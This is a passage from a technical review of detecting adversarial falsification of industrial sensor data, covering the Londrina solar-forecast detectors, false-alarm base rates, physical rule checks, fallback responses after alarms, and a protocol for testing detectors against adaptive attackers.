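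minimise R² + (1/(νn)) Σ sᵢ, subject to ‖φ(zᵢ) − c‖² ≤ R² + sᵢ and sᵢ ≥ 0.

The transformation φ lets the boundary curve around the data, and sᵢ measures how far profile i lies outside the boundary. The setting ν caps the share of training windows that can fall outside the boundary. With ν = 0.1, up to 10% of the legitimate training windows can fall outside.

Local outlier factor (LOF) draws no single boundary. It compares how crowded the data is around a new profile with how crowded it is around that profile's neighbours. In slightly simplified form,

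LOF(z) = (average density at the k nearest neighbours of z) / (density at z),

where the density at a point is 1 divided by its average distance to its own k nearest neighbours. Suppose a new profile lies 3 units from its neighbours on average, and they lie 1 unit from theirs. The densities are 1/3 and 1, so the score is 3. A typical legitimate profile scores about 1. A setting called contamination fixes the alarm threshold by stating what share of the training windows should score above it.

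LOF compares local densities, which could help with solar data. Clear days have similar profiles that lie close together, while cloudy days vary and lie far apart. LOF can therefore flag a small departure from the clear-day pattern and still accept a larger one among cloudy days. Attack readings left in the training data do LOF so much harm because it depends on only a few neighbours.

### Forecast error with the detector in place

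The table shows how much the attack raised each network's error above its normal level, with and without a detector.

| ε | LSTM, no detector | LSTM, SVM | LSTM, LOF | TCN, no detector | TCN, SVM | TCN, LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80% | 78% | 77% | 227% | 50% | 45% |
| 0.10 | 218% | 56% | 54% | 128% | 27% | 24% |
| 0.15 | 369% | 60% | 58% | 711% | 25% | 20% |
| 0.20 | 499% | 113% | 57% | 962% | 70% | 22% |

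The best-known result is for the TCN at 0.15, where the detector with LOF cut the increase from 711% to 20%, but it made almost no difference for the LSTM at 0.05.

The replacement windows probably explain much of this difference. With LOF, the LSTM's error stayed between 2,116 and 2,427 watts at every perturbation size, compared with 2,466 to 8,213 watts without a detector. Most of the remaining error therefore seems to come from forecasting with out-of-date windows. Replacing a window adds about as much error as a small attack does, so blocking a small attack gains little. Santana and colleagues suggest that the TCN is less affected because the LSTM relies more on the order of the readings, which a replacement disrupts.

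In its conclusion, the study gives 77.60% as the largest increase in error with the detector in place, but its table lists an increase of 113.19% for the LSTM with the SVM at 0.20. The higher figure is the one to cite as the study's worst case.

The table also leaves out the error when the detector is running and no attack is under way. A plant would operate this way nearly every day of the year, and each false alarm would replace good data with old data.

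The detector's average F1 score is high, at close to 0.9. But in two of the three timing patterns the attacker altered about half of the data, and a detector that rejected everything would score 0.67 if half the windows were attacked. The researchers also don't describe any step to keep the altered readings physically possible. If some of the false readings showed power at midnight or negative output, a one-line rule would have caught them without machine learning, and part of the F1 score may come from these easy cases.

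F1 also does not predict which classifier protects the forecast better. The SVM had higher F1 and precision in the statistical tests, and LOF had higher recall, but LOF left a smaller forecast error in all eight comparisons. F1 counts a missed attack and a false alarm equally, although a missed attack can do much more damage to a forecast.

### DODEM and its two models

Gungor and colleagues tested the same two classifiers on simulated engine data and got a clearer result. They used 37 features: eight simple statistics, four measures of irregularity, and 25 that a neural network learned by reconstructing deliberately corrupted sensor data. Their score was F2, which counts a missed attack four times as heavily as a false alarm. In terms of true positives (TP), false negatives (FN) and false positives (FP),

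F2 = 5TP / (5TP + 4FN + FP).

LOF averaged 89% and the SVM 63%. These figures overstate how well both methods would work in a plant, because the researchers report the best score from six settings of each, and an operator would have to choose a setting before knowing which one worked best.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. LOF also had the better recall at Londrina, and F2 weights recall more heavily than precision. The engine experiment also tried much smaller values of ν, down to 0.001, which made it easier for the SVM to avoid false alarms. Neither result would settle the choice for a different plant, but its operators can test both detectors on their own data in an afternoon.

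LOF's score depended heavily on how many windows the researchers attacked. On the FD003 subset, its F2 was 98% when they attacked 20% of the test data and 78% when they attacked 1%. False alarms explain the drop better than the reason Gungor and colleagues give, which is that the classifiers have trouble recognising attacks when they are scarce. A detector that caught every attack and wrongly flagged 1.4% of clean windows would have an F2 of 99% with 20% of windows attacked and 78% with 1% attacked. The scarcity explanation is doubtful because the detector finishes training before the test and should score a window the same way however many others are false.

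After an alarm, DODEM switches models instead of replacing the data. The researchers trained each predictor normally, then made a second version by retraining it on perturbed examples as well, which they generated with a substitute model built from a different subset of the engine data. The retrained version's errors were 40% smaller on average when every input was attacked, but it was noticeably worse on clean data. DODEM therefore sends windows that pass the check to the standard model and flagged windows to the retrained one. Across three attack methods, this reduced the error by up to 64.6% compared with using only the standard model, and by up to 52% compared with using only the retrained one.

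Switching has an advantage over Londrina's replacement because after a false alarm the prediction still uses current data, though it is somewhat less accurate. But a flagged window that really has been falsified also goes into a model, and the retrained model may not withstand a kind of tampering it wasn't trained on. For instance, replacing a reading with an arbitrary value might mislead both versions of the model.

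### How many alarms are real

If the Londrina detector checks a window with every new reading, it makes 96 decisions a day, or 35,040 a year. With N windows a year, A of them attacked, recall r and a false-alarm rate f on clean windows, the share of alarms that are real is

rA / ( rA + f(N − A) ).

Suppose an attacker falsifies 20 windows in a year and the detector catches 90% of them, or 18. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector also raises about 350 false alarms, so only about 5% of its alarms are real.

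Santana and colleagues used thresholds ranging from well below 1% to well above it. The table's figures are based on the assumptions that each setting rejects the same share of new windows as its nominal share for training windows, and that recall stays at 90%.

| Setting | Nominal false-alarm rate | False alarms a year | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, ν = 0.4 | 40% | 14,008 | 0.1% |
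| SVM, ν = 0.1 | 10% | 3,502 | 0.5% |
| For comparison | 1% | 350 | 5% |
| LOF, contamination 0.0005 | 0.05% | 18 | 51% |
| LOF, contamination 0.00025 | 0.025% | 9 | 67% |

Even the strictest SVM setting they tried would give almost ten false alarms a day. This is consistent with their good F1 scores, because F1 depends on how common attacks are. If half of all windows are attacked, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest has an F1 of 0.90. In a year with only 20 attacked windows, the same detector would have an F1 of 0.01.

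A plant shouldn't rely on the LOF rows, even though they look far better. In the researchers' tests, the SVM had much better precision than LOF, the opposite of what would have happened if the settings carried over to new data. One explanation is that LOF flagged many more legitimate windows than its setting implied, because the test months, July and August, differed from the training months.

Such drift is common. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check*, built a detector for energy forecasters that accept inputs of any length. It feeds several shortened versions of an input to the forecaster and raises an alarm if the forecasts disagree. They set their thresholds to reject about 1% of clean inputs, but on the rest of the data the false-alarm rate ranged from zero to 7.2%. The highest figure comes from five false alarms among 69 inputs, so some of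 the spread is due to chance. At Londrina, a 7.2% rate would mean about 2,500 false alarms a year.

The same false-alarm rate also produces more alarms at plants where the detector makes decisions more often. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, converts false-alarm rates into alarms per day before comparing detectors. For a detector that decides every 30 seconds, a rate of 0.1% gives about three false alarms a day, three times as many as Londrina would get at 1%. The detector by Albarrak and colleagues, which combines a neural network with a large set of decision trees, has a false-positive rate of 0.49%. This would give 172 false alarms a year at Londrina, but 423 a day at a plant that checked every second.

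Office security teams have known this problem for decades as the base-rate fallacy. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, cites measurements from one large operation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. Industrial plants may do better because they have fewer kinds of alert, but attacks on them are also rare.

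False alarms would come in bunches because neighbouring windows share nearly all their readings, so one afternoon of unusual readings can set off dozens of alarms in a row. Grouping each run into a single incident leaves staff with much less work than the table suggests. It also lowers the count of real incidents, because 20 falsified windows in a row would count as one five-hour attack.

Another remedy is to use two thresholds. Crossing the loose one can trigger an automatic response that does little harm if the alarm is false, while crossing the strict one, or several alarms in succession, alerts a person. Requiring four rejected windows in a row would delay the alert by 45 minutes at Londrina, which is acceptable for a small solar plant but much too slow for a chemical reactor.

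Raising the threshold until the alarms stop may also make the detector miss attacks. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026) lists three reasons a detector can miss an attack: its model of normal operation is out of date, its scores barely separate attacks from normal data, or its threshold is set wrong. Changing the threshold fixes only the last. Londrina's training data runs from December to June, so a burst of alarms in October might call for retraining on spring data rather than raising the threshold.

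### Checks on physical relations

A statistical detector learns what a plant's data usually looks like, while a physical check tests whether the readings obey a rule that holds even when the plant is running unusually. For example, if water flows into a tank faster than it flows out, the level must rise.

Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, extracted such rules automatically from clean recordings of water plants. They designed the rules to screen training data that several plants contribute to a shared detector, but the same rules can check live readings. One kind of rule links a pump to a flow: when the pump runs steadily, the meter after it should show close to its usual value, and when the pump is off, it should show none. The other balances a tank. Over each five-second interval, the change in level ΔL should satisfy

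| ΔL − ( a₁F₁ + a₂F₂ + … + c ) | ≤ tolerance,

where F₁, F₂ and so on are the metered flows and the coefficients come from the clean data. In one of the SWaT attacks, the false level reading fell by a millimetre a second while the flow meters showed the tank filling, which broke the rule clearly.

Five rules caught 12 of SWaT's 35 attacks, and nine rules caught 20. The remaining 15 didn't break any of the nine rules often enough to count as detected. A rule can only cover quantities that the plant measures. Nijsse and colleagues also tried the method on a boiler and steam-turbine testbed, where it found no pump-to-flow rules and only three weak balances. The approach suits plants that move liquid between metered tanks, but is of little use in many others.

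Physical rules can also produce false alarms, for example while a pump is starting. The researchers rejected a batch of data only if more than 1% of its rows broke a rule, and they rejected none of 25 untampered batches. In the worst of these, 0.51% of the rows broke a rule. At that rate, a live check that raised an alarm for every rule-breaking row would raise 88 a day, so it needs a similar allowance.

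Neither approach detects replayed readings. When the researchers shuffled blocks of genuine past readings, the data broke rules only where the blocks met, in at most 0.36% of rows, so it went undetected. Blakely compared 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and a real test loop that circulates liquid sodium, allowing each a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The detectors ranged from simple statistics to neural networks and methods that learn cause and effect, and none caught replayed readings on either system. Signing each reading together with a timestamp and a running count is a much better defence against replay.

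Blakely's other results favour simple methods. On the real plant, the best of four classical statistical detectors flagged nearly every altered reading in seven of nine kinds of disturbance, while the better of two neural networks never flagged more than 12%. The neural networks had done well on two kinds in the simulator, so a plant should be wary of a neural detector whose good scores all come from simulated data. The comparison doesn't include LOF or the one-class SVM. Both processes also ran almost entirely at steady state, which probably helped the simple methods, whereas a solar plant's output is never steady for long.

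The attacks a detector misses also depend on what it measures. One of the 11 measured only how quickly readings changed, and it did no better than chance against a constant offset, because shifting every reading by the same amount leaves the differences between them unchanged. A plain limit alarm, which goes off when a reading leaves its permitted range, raised no false alarms but missed nearly everything except the largest disturbances. Londrina's 11 statistics include both levels and measures of order, so they avoid the first of these weaknesses.

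A patient attacker can also craft false readings that fit the laws of physics. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) describes work on water networks in which false readings consistent with conservation of water went undetected for long periods. The attacker needed to know only about the attacked sensors and their surroundings.

Some recent detectors combine the two approaches. *ISTGPT* (Zhang, Xi and colleagues, 2026) used a large language model to read a plant's documents and diagrams along with its data, and to draw up a graph of which sensors and actuators affect one another. A neural network then learned normal behaviour using that graph. The detector's average F1 on SWaT and WADI was 91.7%, compared with 89.1% for the best of 12 earlier methods. The gain is small, but the graph took less than seven minutes on average to build and saves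 engineers much of the work of writing rules by hand.

A related kind of check monitors the controller. *SRLR* (Zhou, Sourav and colleagues, 2025) recovers a PLC's control rules as readable formulas from its inputs and outputs alone, and flags any command that departs from them. It assumes that the sensor readings are true, so if an attacker sends a false tank level and the PLC responds as programmed, it flags nothing. The method can reveal a compromised controller, but it can't replace a check on the readings.

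Few physical rules apply to a single series of solar output. Output should be zero at night, and it shouldn't exceed what the panels could produce under a clear sky at that hour. These checks take almost no effort and are worth doing before any statistical tests, though an attacker can still insert false values within those limits. Adding a sunlight sensor would allow a much tighter rule.

### What to do after an alarm

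Once the detector rejects a window, the forecaster needs some other input or the operator needs some other forecast. Each substitute gets worse with time, at a rate that depends on the process. If an operator can tolerate an error of m and the true value can change by at most v per hour, then holding the last good value is safe for about

t = m / v hours.

A tank that is 40 centimetres above its low mark and can lose 2 centimetres a minute could reach the mark in 20 minutes. On a clear day with 12 hours of sun, solar output changes fastest just after sunrise and just before sunset, at about 26% of the day's peak per hour. If the tolerance is 10% of the peak, a value held at those times stays within tolerance for 23 minutes, which covers one reading. A value held from noon lasts about 1.7 hours. A passing cloud can make a held value wrong within minutes at any time of day.

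Londrina's detector creates a further difficulty because it holds a whole window. If the window covers a day, a single false reading stays in the input for 96 successive windows. If the detector rejects all of them, the last accepted window will be a day old by the time the false reading drops out. Before then, the forecaster may be working at dusk from data that ends at noon. After the first hour, a better substitute would be the accepted window from the same time on the previous day, which at least matches the sun's position.

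A held window also does the most harm when the alarm is false and the weather really has changed. If a storm arrives and the detector rejects the sudden drop in output, the model keeps forecasting sunshine when grid operators most need an accurate forecast.

Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Detect, Repair and Audit*, avoid some of this by repairing suspicious windows of data used to forecast electricity demand. They clean the live data instead of passing an old window to the forecaster, which they warn "would replay an outdated pattern". Their program finds the most similar window in the same customer's history, splits the suspicious window into a slow trend and faster detail, and shrinks the detail until it resembles the old window's. This removed 62% of the distortion on average.

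Repair can also make a forecast worse. Shi and colleagues found that forecast error rose by more than 1% after repair in 12.7% of windows with a standard smoothing filter and 5.4% with their own method. Adding a confidence check, which leaves a window unrepaired if nothing in the customer's history is similar enough, cut their method's rate to 2.1%. The rate rose to 8.4% in an unfamiliar season and 9.7% for rare events, with barely half of the rejected windows passing the check. Because the method mostly preserves the slow trend, it would also do little against an attacker who raised the readings gradually.

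When an input does not pass the confidence check, the system falls back on a persistence forecast, which assumes demand will continue as before. Simple fallbacks like this are easy to understand and hard to manipulate, provided they use data from before the tampering began.

The table gives rough estimates for Londrina, again with a tolerance of about 10% of peak output.

| Response | How long it stays safe | What ends it |
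|---|---|---|
| Hold the last accepted window | One reading in the morning or evening, about 1.7 hours from noon | The sun moves or clouds arrive |
| Use the same time on the previous day | A day or two in settled weather | The weather changes, or the earlier data was false too |
| Forecast from an independent weather service | Weeks | Dirt or a fault changes what the panels produce |
| Use a meter at the grid connection that reports by another route | Until its next calibration is due | An intruder reaches that route as well |
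| Call an operator | Depends on the stopgap in use | Nobody answers, or staff have stopped believing the alarms |

Calling an operator is the only response that can end the attack, but it gives the model no data. One of the other responses has to run until somebody has investigated the alarm, which could take all weekend at an unstaffed site. The operator also needs a separate source to check the readings against. The inverter's own display would be enough in most cases, but calling the vendor helps little if the readings were altered in the vendor's cloud.

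A sensible response at Londrina would be to hold the last window for one reading, then switch to the previous day's, and call someone if the alarm lasts an hour. None of this is necessary at night, since the correct output is zero. Operators of a larger plant would want the independent meter from the start.

Whatever the response, staff should keep rejected windows out of the next round of training. They should store these windows separately, marked as suspect, with a record of the values the forecaster used instead. Those substitute values should also stay out of training, because a detector trained on them would learn to treat exact repeats as normal and be slower to detect a replay.

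## Testing the detector against an attacker who knows it

A detector can score well against attacks that ignore it and still fail in use, because attackers who know about it can look for false readings that both mislead the model and pass the detector. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is complete, using knowledge of the defence and limited only by the threat model. If the defender then changes the detector, the test has to be repeated with an attack on the new version.

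### What happened to published detectors

Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers against three attackers. One attacker didn't know there was a detector, another knew its design but not its trained parameters, and the third knew everything about it. Six detectors did much worse than expected even against the attacker who was unaware of them. Against the attacker who knew everything, five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images such as handwritten digits.

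Two of the detectors used neural networks to recognise altered images. They caught nearly all perturbations from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the method used in the Londrina study. On handwritten digits, they also caught about 98% of perturbations from a stronger attack that targeted only the classifier. Carlini and Wagner then attacked the classifier and detector together, and every attempt succeeded. The changes to the images were only about 10% larger than those needed to fool the classifier alone.

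Another defence blurred each image before classifying it, which removed FGSM perturbations. But blurring is averaging, so an attacker can treat it as one more layer of the network and calculate a perturbation that survives it. The blur gave no protection against that attack.

By 2020, researchers were testing nearly all new defences against adaptive attacks, up from almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen defences from leading conferences and got past all of them using known techniques. The original testers had often reused an attack designed for an earlier defence, or had the attack optimise for something other than beating the defence, so that even a perfect search could fail. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own. The claim that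 a detector "withstood adaptive attacks" therefore means little without a description of the attacks.

### Whether detection is easier than resistance

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that noticing a false input and giving the right answer despite it are closely related tasks, although noticing sounds easier.

Let d(x, x̂) be the distance between a legitimate input x and an altered one x̂. Suppose that for a share 1 − β of legitimate inputs, the detector accepts x, the classifier labels it correctly, and for every x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε, either the detector rejects x̂ or the classifier still labels it correctly. It is then possible to build a classifier that never rejects anything and that, for at least the same share of inputs, labels every x̂ within ε/2 of x correctly. It works like this:

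1. If the detector accepts x̂, output the label of x̂.
2. Otherwise, search the inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, x′, and output the label of x′.

The search has at least one point to find, because x is within ε/2 of x̂. Any x′ it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so by assumption the label of x′ is correct.

If the detector is a neural network, the search is usually far too slow to run, so the theorem doesn't rule out a fast, robust detector for a task where nobody can build a fast, robust classifier. Tramèr argues that such a detector would still be surprising, because the slow classifier needs no more training data than the detector did, and the evidence so far suggests that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power.

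This gives a way to check whether a detector's results are plausible. One published detector reportedly achieved 75% accuracy against perturbations of size 2.9, which implies a slow classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45. The best known classifier achieved 30%. Of the 14 detectors that Tramèr examined, 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed, mostly because their designers had tested them only against fixed attacks. The theory fits well for defences with mathematical guarantees. One classifier guaranteed 39% accuracy at a given distance, and one detector guaranteed 37% at twice that distance. Rejecting inputs thus roughly doubles the perturbation a defence can handle, which is useful but far from a solution.

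Tramèr's theorem is about predicting labels, but its proof also works for a forecaster if "correct" means within a stated error of the true value. If distance is measured as the number of falsified readings, a detector that withstands any k false readings implies that a slow forecaster exists that withstands k/2. Sandberg and Teixeira's result on recovering falsified signals in linear systems involves the same halving.

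Later theory includes computing time in the definition. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) limits the computing power of both sides and has the attacker submit a batch of inputs. A defence succeeds if it accepts genuine batches and, for any batch the attacker can produce, either raises an alarm or keeps its error rate low. The attacker's inputs need not be close to genuine ones, but the batch must look like ordinary data. Judging a whole batch suits sensor data better, because a week of odd windows may be strong evidence of tampering even though a single one is weak evidence. However, the definition assumes independent inputs, and neighbouring windows of solar output share most of their readings.

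### How much room a plant leaves the attacker

Industrial researchers reasonably reply that attackers have less room here than they do with images, because they can write to only a few sensors, must respect physical laws, and risk an alarm with every trial. Ozbek and colleagues cite Erba's work as showing that such constraints substantially change the set of possible attacks.

Attacks on sensor data aren't always more constrained than attacks on images. A perturbed image has to look unchanged to a person, but an attacker hiding a fault can change a reading by any amount, as long as the result seems normal. Having few writable sensors didn't protect the detector at the WADI water testbed, where falsifying 4 of 82 sensors was enough to hide most attack readings.

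Bouferroum and colleagues built a jamming detector, CITADEL, and attacked it in many ways under physical limits, which makes it a good test of the reply. Jamming means drowning out a radio link with interference. CITADEL detects it from measurements of how a Wi-Fi signal changes between transmitter and receiver at each of 52 frequencies. A tiny model on the sensor screens each window of measurements and passes suspicious ones to a larger system, which combines a classifier with three anomaly scores. Without adversarial changes, CITADEL detected all jamming of known types and 97.1% of jamming of unfamiliar types, with false alarms on 0.4% of harmless windows.

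Each perturbation had to stay within limits on its power, how fast it changed over time, and how much it differed between neighbouring frequencies. The table shows the highest evasion reported for each attack.

| Attack | Highest evasion | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients, with full knowledge | 0.57% | Sweeping jamming |
| Perturbations made on substitute models | 1.95% | Short bursts of an unfamiliar type |
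| Up to 5,000 trial inputs per window | 11.7% | The same bursts, 5% of which CITADEL missed anyway |
| A trained perturbation generator, Magmaw | 57.9% | Sweeping jamming |
| Replay through a breached gateway | 93.7% | Second stage only |

The paper's abstract reports an average evasion rate below 5% for the strongest generator. That average is for a perturbation limit of 0.05 and includes a rate of 16.3% for sweeping jamming. At 0.10, the largest limit tested, the evasion rate for sweeping jamming was 57.9%.

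These results also show that the full-knowledge test was too weak. An attacker who knows everything can do anything a less informed attacker can, so the true figure for full knowledge must be at least 57.9%. Yet a gradient attack on both stages at once got nothing past CITADEL under the same perturbation limit. Bouferroum and colleagues say the two stages pull the gradients in different directions, which explains why this attack failed, but an attack using a generator still got through. They also find it reassuring that one gradient step did as well as 100, but that can equally mean the extra steps made no progress.

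Magmaw succeeded mostly by getting past the small first model. Bouferroum and colleagues argue that this isn't a security breach, because any jamming strong enough to harm the link would reach the second stage and be obvious there. They altered recorded measurements rather than transmitting the perturbations, so they couldn't check whether the disguised jamming still harmed the link. A cautious operator could send every window to the second stage, but this would take much more computation. Even at the second stage, Magmaw evaded detection in 18.5% of windows for one unfamiliar type of jamming.

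The threat model excludes tampering with sensor hardware, breaking into the authenticated channel and inserting fabricated measurements. An appendix relaxes this by letting an attacker alter data at the gateway between the two stages, and the 93.7% figure comes from that setting. Random changes evaded detection at most 13.5% of the time, but combined attacks always succeeded. The researchers recommend authenticated connections and a unique code on each window to stop replay.

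CITADEL therefore partly supports the industrial reply. Physical limits seem to help against an attacker who can only transmit radio waves, although the weak gradient test makes it hard to say how much. They help far less against someone who can write to the data path, because a recording of real measurements already satisfies those limits.

### Making harmless data look hostile

An attacker can also use a detector against its owners by feeding it harmless data that it will flag. In *Uncovering and Understanding FPR Manipulation Attack in Industrial IoT Networks* (January 2026), Ahsan and Liu tested this on four neural-network detectors that monitor network traffic. They assume that the attacker controls one authorised device and knows nothing about the detector's design or training data, and that the traffic is unencrypted.

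The device sent valid messages with ordinary sensor readings but an unusual form. All four detectors had correctly accepted every normal message of this type. One flagged 80% of the altered messages as attacks, and the other three flagged all of them. Three of the four were more than 90% confident in most of these wrong answers, so a stricter threshold would have helped little.

Ahsan and Liu then simulated a security team that can investigate 120 alerts an hour and receives 115 to 119. They report that when false alerts made up about 1–16% of all alerts, waiting time for genuine alerts rose from 9.5 hours to 11.4 hours over a day. They call these figures averages in one place and cumulative totals in another. Totals seem more likely, because a team that can investigate more alerts than it receives is unlikely to fall nine hours behind. In that case, the extra two hours add an average of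 about three seconds to the wait for each of the day's 2,300 or more genuine alerts.

A real attack could do much more damage than that, because its false alerts would add to the genuine ones, whereas the simulation kept the total fixed and replaced genuine alerts with false ones. At 30 seconds per alert, the team can handle 120 an hour. If it received 115 genuine alerts and 20 false ones an hour, it would fall behind by 15 an hour, or 360 a day, which is three hours of work.

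Grouping alerts by device would give staff fewer items to review and lead them to the device that is actually compromised. Retraining the detectors on the altered messages is less attractive. It stopped the false alarms, but one detector's recall for a type of database attack fell from 92% to 19%, and that detector no longer recognised port scans (searches for open network services). Its overall accuracy fell only from 95% to 94%, because most of the data is harmless traffic. Another detector's accuracy fell to about 52%.

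At Londrina, false alarms could harm the forecast directly, because each one replaces current data with an old window. An attacker satisfied with that much harm could submit readings odd enough for the detector to reject, without calculating a perturbation.

### A protocol for the test

The tester should write down the attacker's knowledge and access before running any tests, with separate entries for the forecaster and the detector. Otherwise the tester may be tempted to adjust the attacker until the detector passes. The tests should include one attacker who knows everything and another who has only what a real intruder could plausibly obtain.

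The attack then has to aim at the whole system. With f for the forecaster, s for the detector's score, τ for its alarm threshold and A for the set of changes the threat model allows, the attacker's problem is to

maximise | f(x + a) − f(x) | over a in A, subject to s(x + a) ≤ τ.

Many detectors include steps that are hard to attack using gradients. LOF's score, for example, can change abruptly when a profile's nearest neighbours change. The tester can replace such steps with a smooth approximation when calculating gradients, or use trial inputs instead of gradients. Tramèr and colleagues describe both methods and advise starting with the simplest attack that covers the full defence.

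It is best to run several attacks and record the detector's worst result on each window. If three attacks each get past the detector on a different 30% of windows, with no overlap, an attacker who can choose among them succeeds on 90%. Reporting only the most successful single attack would give 30%.

The test should cover perturbation sizes from those that barely move the forecast to complete freedom to rewrite the window. Small sizes matter because a detector may miss small changes that still do harm. When the attacker can rewrite the whole window, the detector should fail, since the attacker can send a genuine sunny day's readings during a storm. If the detector still appears to catch most attacks, the attack used in the test is probably broken. Tramèr found a published example in which a detector of altered digit images reportedly worked even when the permitted change exceeded the average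 distance to the nearest image of a different digit.

The tester should apply physical limits at every step of the attack. If the tester removes physically impossible values only at the end, this may also remove much of the perturbation, and the detector will look better than it is. The test should also run on a continuous stream, with the response to alarms switched on, so that it includes the effects of old windows and repeated alarms.

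Carlini and Wagner suggest reporting, at a minimum, the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate. For a plant, it is more useful to set a daily number of alarms that staff can handle and measure detection at that alarm rate. The evaluation should also report harm to the process, such as lost power output or missed repairs, both under attack and on ordinary days.

### How scores on SWaT become too high

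Data from the SWaT water treatment testbed shows why the split between training and test data matters. The random split that Ozbek and colleagues used for ten of their 11 detectors put 70% of readings in training, 15% in validation and 15% in testing. Tank levels hardly change from one second to the next. The chance that at least one of a normal test reading's two immediate neighbours is in the training data is

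1 − 0.3² = 0.91.

A detector that had merely memorised its training data would therefore find most normal test readings familiar and raise few false alarms.

The random split also affects the alarm threshold, which the researchers set using labelled attack readings in the validation data. During a long attack, there is a 96% chance (1 − 0.85²⁰) that the validation data includes at least one of the ten readings before or the ten after a given test reading. The threshold is therefore tuned to the same attacks it is tested on, whereas the next attack on a working plant will be new.

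Ozbek and colleagues acknowledge that neighbouring readings can end up on both sides of the split, but they don't measure how much this raises the scores. Their remaining detector, an LSTM autoencoder, used data in time order and still had the highest score on clean data. That is mildly reassuring, but this detector evaluated 30-reading windows instead of single readings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shuffling. Testing the same detector with both kinds of split would isolate it. A split by time should also leave a gap between the parts, such as the 128 windows Bouferroum and colleagues used, so that no test window overlaps a training window.

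Lenient scoring can inflate results even more. Under a rule often called point adjustment, a detector that flags even one reading during an attack gets credit for every reading in it. The SWaT data that Ozbek and colleagues used has 54,621 attack readings and 395,298 normal ones. If the attack readings form 36 attacks of equal length, each attack lasts about 1,500 readings, so a useless detector that flags 1% of readings at random is almost certain to flag at least one reading in every attack. The table shows this detector's expected scores.

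| Scoring | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each reading counts separately | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| One flag counts for the whole attack | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

With point adjustment, random guessing scores higher than any of the 11 real detectors does without it, the best of which scores 0.88. The rule has a sensible motive, because an operator may need only one alarm to respond to an attack. It would be fairer to report the number of attacks detected alongside the number of false alarms per day. The random detector's results would then be 36 of 36 attacks detected and 864 false alarms on a normal day.

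### The Londrina detector under this protocol

Santana and colleagues tested two detectors with two forecasting networks, which is more than many studies do. They came closest to an adaptive test by including a pattern of alternating true and false readings, which they chose because earlier work had found it hard for another kind of detector to catch.

| Test | What they did | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
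| Attacker's knowledge | Stated it for the data and the forecaster | What the attacker knows about the detector |
| Attack on the whole system | Increased the substitute forecaster's error | A perturbation that must also pass the detector |
| Attack strength | FGSM with three timing patterns | Attacks with many steps, and the worst result for each window |
| Perturbation size | Four sizes from 0.05 to 0.20 | Smaller sizes, and complete freedom |
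| Physical limits | None described | No output at night, none below zero, none above the clear-sky maximum |
| Split by time | Trained on December to June, tested on July and August | Other seasons |
| False alarms | Precision, recall and F1 | Alarms per day on unaltered data |
| Harm | Forecast error under attack | Error with no attack, and the cost of wrong forecasts |
| Attacks that cause false alarms | None | Readings meant to trigger replacement |

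In Carlini and Wagner's terms, the Londrina attacker doesn't know the detector exists. The published F1 of about 0.9 measures how well the detector catches that attacker when the attacker uses FGSM. It gives little evidence of how well the detector would catch a better-informed attacker.

The attacker could easily learn more about the detector. The detector learns only from legitimate readings, and the attacker has already stolen many of those to train the substitute forecaster. The 11 statistics are in a published paper. The attacker could therefore train a copy of the detector and test perturbations on it in private, so being unable to query the real one protects the plant less than it seems to.

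Tramèr's plausibility check also gives some reason for doubt. With LOF in place, an attack of size 0.15 raised the error of the temporal convolutional network (TCN) by only 20%. If that held against every attack of this size, a slow forecaster could be built that is about as accurate under attacks of size 0.075. Without a detector, an attack of only 0.05 raised the TCN's error by 227%. Training a TCN on perturbed inputs and attacking it at 0.075 would show whether such accuracy is realistic.

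An adaptive attack might still be harder than these arguments suggest. If a window holds 96 readings and 48 of them fall in daylight, keeping 11 statistics almost unchanged leaves the attacker about 37 independent ways to alter a single window. But if the detector checks a new window with every reading, each reading adds 11 more statistics to preserve and only one more value to choose. The attacker would then have to rely on the variation the detector tolerates, which is large for a plant with passing clouds.

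The easiest missing test is to run the trained detector on the unaltered data from July and August, which contain 5,952 windows at one per reading. This would measure the detector's false alarms per day and the forecast error they cause. If that error is close to what a small attack causes, the plant would do better to fix the replacement step before anyone spends time on an adaptive attack.
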